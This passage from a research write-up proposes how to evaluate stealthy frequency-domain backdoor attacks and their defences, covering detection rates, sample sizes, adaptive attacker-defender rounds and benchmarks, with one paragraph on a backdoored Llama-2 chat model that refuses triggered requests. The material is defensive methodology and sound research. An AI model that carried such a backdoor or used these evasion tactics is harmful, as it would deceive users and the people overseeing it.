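| Defence | Method | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | Trains without labels, filters the data, then fine-tunes | 94.1 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
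| MOTH | Adds training that pushes classes further apart | 93.3 → 90.1 | 98.3 → 0.8 |
| CBD | Corrects for misleading statistical links during training | 85.3 → 86.6 | 97.5 → 5.2 |
| FIP | Fine-tunes using a measure of how much each weight matters | 93.6 → 90.4 | 99.0 → 10.4 |
| ASD | Separates clean from suspect data during training | 93.8 → 92.4 | 99.9 → 25.0 |
| MM-BD | Looks for a class with an abnormally large margin | 91.0 → 87.8 | 99.4 → 94.9 |

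Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LADDER is weaker against defenders who can inspect the model or control training. In the data-poisoning setting, the victim is such a defender. Low-frequency triggers therefore survive blurring much better than they survive careful training by the victim.

### The conditions to hold fixed

The main experiment should use the data-poisoning setting, because five of the six attacks were designed for it. It can also include the sixth, WaveAttack, if its generator produces the poisoned images in advance. A separate supply-chain experiment would give the attacker control of training and leave out defences that filter the training set.

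Researchers should save all poisoned images as ordinary 8-bit files before using them, measure the trigger in both the training and test files, and compute the attack success rate on those same test files. For WaveAttack, this would show which images its PSNR describes. DUBA needs the same check because Gao and colleagues raise two mixing settings from 0.4 in training to 0.6 at test time. They call the result a stronger trigger, but in their printed formula a higher setting gives the trigger less weight.

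Visibility should be tested with human viewers as well as PSNR. One group could see a clean image and its triggered version side by side and pick the altered one. If they can't see the trigger, they'll be right about half the time. A second group should judge images without seeing the original, which is closer to what a real user would face.

The evaluation should vary the poisoning rate because the two kinds of stealth may require different amounts of poison. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, FTrojan reached a high attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and road signs once the poisoning rate was at least 1%, and its main tests used 5%. Adap-Blend needs a much lower rate to stay hidden. Testing rates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 10% would cover the published settings and show whether a combined attack both works and stays hidden at any of them.

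The evaluation should cover at least three kinds of network, including a vision transformer, and both 32-pixel and 224-pixel images. Liu and colleagues searched for LADDER's trigger with each of four networks, including a vision transformer, and tested it on all four. The ASR was at least 99% in all 16 pairings. But they tested only whether the attack worked, so the results don't show whether a defence would do better on one network than another.

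Each backdoored model should have a clean counterpart with the same architecture, training settings and random seed. A further control would be a model trained on the triggered images with all their labels correct. This model has no backdoor, so a model detector that flags it is reacting to unusual training images.

### What to measure

The main score for a detector should be its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), with the threshold set on separate clean data. Differences between averages can be misleading. Liu and colleagues propose detecting LADDER by measuring how steeply the strength of an image's frequencies falls as frequency increases. The average slope is −1.89 for clean images and −1.82 for LADDER images, and they call the slope a feasible way to tell the two apart. But the slopes of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.38. If the slopes are normally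 distributed, a threshold with a 1% FPR would catch only about 1.6% of LADDER images.

ASR is too narrow a measure for erasure defences because it counts only the attacker's exact target. The problem is easiest to see in language models. In a 2026 test, a backdoor made a Llama-2 chat model answer any triggered request with one fixed refusal. Disabling 32 of the model's attention heads cut the ASR from 99.6% to 65.2%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests, often with only slightly different wording. Disabling heads also worsened its answers to ordinary requests.

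Choosing the defence with the lowest ASR can even mean choosing the wrong one. Another method in the same test subtracted a "backdoor direction" from the activations at one layer. Its ASR was lowest at layer 20, but it gave about ten times as many good answers at layer 11.

An image classifier can also avoid the target class and still be wrong. The experiment should therefore report a recovery rate:

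recovery = accuracy on triggered images / accuracy on the same images without the trigger

For example, suppose a model correctly classifies 95 of 100 clean stop signs, and an attacker wants triggered stop signs classified as speed-limit signs. After a defence is applied, the model classifies the triggered versions as 40 stop signs, 55 yield signs and 5 speed-limit signs. The attack success rate (ASR) is only 5%, which makes the defence look successful, but the recovery rate is only 42% (40 of 95). The evaluation should report benign accuracy alongside both figures and set a limit on the acceptable loss, such as two percentage points.

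### How many models are enough?

Small samples leave a lot of room for error. Suppose a detector finds none of 20 backdoored models. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

so the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%, using a one-sided 95% bound. In the tests of Grond, the attack by Xu and Koffas, no model detector flagged more than 5 of 20 models. Five out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 46%.

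To show with 95% confidence that a defence detects fewer than 5% of backdoored models, a researcher would need to test 59 of them and get no detections. Showing that its false positive rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no false alarms. The MMBD-CSO tests used ten clean models in each setting, which is too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 10%.

Random seeds matter for sample detectors too. Thousands of test images may give a precise TPR for one trained network, but a network trained on the same data with another seed could have a different TPR. The main Adap-Blend results are averages of three runs. A defence that fails in all three runs could still succeed in up to 63% of future runs, by the same one-sided bound. Twenty seeds per setting would be a reasonable minimum, with more for the closest comparisons.

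A detector's usefulness also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have one, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It catches 95 of the 100 backdoored models and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. Cutting the FPR to 0.5% would increase that share to about 66%, whereas raising the TPR to 100% while keeping the FPR at 5% would increase it only to about 17%.

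### Letting both sides adapt

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model, shows why fixed tests aren't enough. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to standard attacks. They designed attacks to get around that obstacle, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. An adaptive test has to target the particular mechanism a defence relies on.

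The same problem affects evaluations of both backdoor attacks and defences. An attack's designers usually choose the settings for the defences they test. FTrojan's designers, for instance, wrote their own version of STRIP and searched for its threshold. They may have done this well, but they had little reason to look for a better variant of the defence.

A fair contest could have four stages:

1. Both sides run their methods as published.
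2. The defender receives the attack's code, generates examples and revises the defence.
3. The attacker receives the revised defence and redesigns the poisoned data, with the same computing budget.
4. The defender runs the revised defence, without further changes, on new models trained with new seeds.

In the second stage, a defender could train a spectral detector on LADDER images or use a two-sided version of STRIP against WaveAttack. In the third, an attacker could try to keep BARBIE's scores within their normal range. The side that revises its method last has an advantage, so the evaluation should report results from every stage.

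An attacker who poisons data must commit to the poison before the victim trains, so they can't keep adjusting it against the finished model, as someone making an adversarial example can. In the MSPC paper's experiments, a trigger optimised to evade detection on one network became detectable after another was trained. The evaluation should therefore hide the victim's final network and seed from the attacker.

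### Separating frequency from latent overlap

If a combined attack evades a defence, the experiment should show which component was responsible. This requires testing four versions of the attack, one with both the frequency and latent components, one with each alone, and one with neither. The SPECTRE results for Blend and Adap-Blend, which use the same picture as a trigger, already provide half of this comparison. The other half would use LADDER's low-frequency pattern as the trigger, first with ordinary poisoning and then with Adap-Blend's latent component (regularisation samples and a weaker, varied trigger in training).

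If SPECTRE caught most LADDER images under ordinary poisoning but few in the combined version, the latent component would explain the evasion. If it already missed them under ordinary poisoning, the low-frequency trigger would account for some of the evasion by itself. The evaluation should then test the same four versions against the spectral detector, the filters and the erasure defences.

The comparison has to allow for differences in trigger strength. Liu and colleagues used random noise of equal L2 norm in different parts of the spectrum as triggers. At a norm of 0.25, low-frequency noise had an ASR of 86.1%, which fell to an average of 81.5% after filtering and other preprocessing. The same preprocessing reduced the ASR of high-frequency noise from 100% to an average of 30.6%. The low-frequency trigger had to be four times as large to reach an ASR of 99.0%.

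A low-frequency trigger might evade a latent detector simply because the network has learned it less well. With one trigger strength on CIFAR-10, FTrojan's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 13.7% at one low frequency to 99.9% at a high one. The experiment should therefore compare low- and high-frequency triggers at equal trigger size and again at equal ASR.

The DUBA paper tests the attack with parts of its frequency processing removed. The spectral detector caught about 65% of images when the attack used only the wavelet and Fourier steps, and 49.96% when it also used the cosine step. This suggests that the cosine step helps the attack evade detection, but it is hard to say how much without the false positive rate. The paper doesn't test how any of the steps affects latent overlap.

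WaveAttack should be tested in modified versions of its own. Xia and colleagues replaced the Haar wavelet with another, but this left both components of the attack in place. A better test would make three changes, one at a time: remove the regularisation samples, use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, and move the trigger from the finest detail to the low frequencies while keeping the size of the change to the image constant.

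### Could existing benchmarks run the experiment?

BackdoorBench is the most convenient starting point. Its first release, in 2022, evaluated eight attacks and nine defences in 8,000 pairings across four datasets, five networks and five poisoning rates. The attacks included the smooth low-frequency trigger of 2021, and the defences included Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. None of those eight attacks was designed for latent overlap. Later releases added FTrojan.

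A shared library would remove many of the differences between papers, because everyone would use the same version of each attack. But it can't provide adaptive tests by itself, since an adaptive attacker would change the default settings. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against adaptive attackers and building standard benchmarks that cover tasks beyond classification.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, offers a better procedure for the final stage. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on large sets of models the teams hadn't seen. The image-classification rounds used coloured polygons and photo filters as triggers, so they didn't test triggers hidden in chosen frequencies or attacks built for latent overlap.

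About half of the models in those rounds had backdoors. At that rate, 95% of the alarms from a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% are correct, compared with 16% when only 1% of models have backdoors. The programme's final report, from 2026, also discusses "natural" Trojans, triggers that work on models nobody has attacked. They are another reason to include many clean models in the evaluation.

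The experiment could combine BackdoorBench's code with TrojAI's hidden test models. Researchers would still have to add SPECTRE, the newer detectors and whichever of DUBA, LADDER, WaveAttack and 3S-Attack are missing, then check each against its original results.

### Which results would count for each side

Both sides should agree on the thresholds before testing begins. The exact values are a matter of judgement, but these would separate clear wins from mixed results.

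| Test, after both sides have adapted | Supports the attack | Supports the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers choose the altered image from a pair | Right about 50% of the time | Right at least 75% of the time |
| Spectral detector, at an FPR of 1% | TPR of 5% or less | TPR of 90% or more |
| Latent-space detector, at an FPR of 1% | TPR of 5% or less | TPR of 90% or more |
| Erasure that costs at most two points of benign accuracy | ASR stays above 50% | ASR matches the clean model's, with recovery of at least 95% |

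An attack said to have both kinds of stealth should pass the first three tests with the same trigger strength and poisoning rate. Passing the spectral test with a faint trigger and the latent test with a different version wouldn't be enough. The erasure test is separate because a backdoor can be hard to detect but easy to remove.

The defender needs only one procedure that works, but must choose it without knowing the attack. Picking the best of ten defences after seeing the results would overstate what a real user could achieve, as it does in the comparison by Xu and Koffas. A fixed sequence of defences would count as one procedure if its combined FPR and loss of accuracy stayed within the limits.

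Some outcomes would support a narrower claim. An attack that succeeds only in the supply-chain setting would matter to people who download models but not to those who train their own. If a detector had a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 1%, defenders could not rely on it, but it would still catch the attack too often for the attack to be called invisible.
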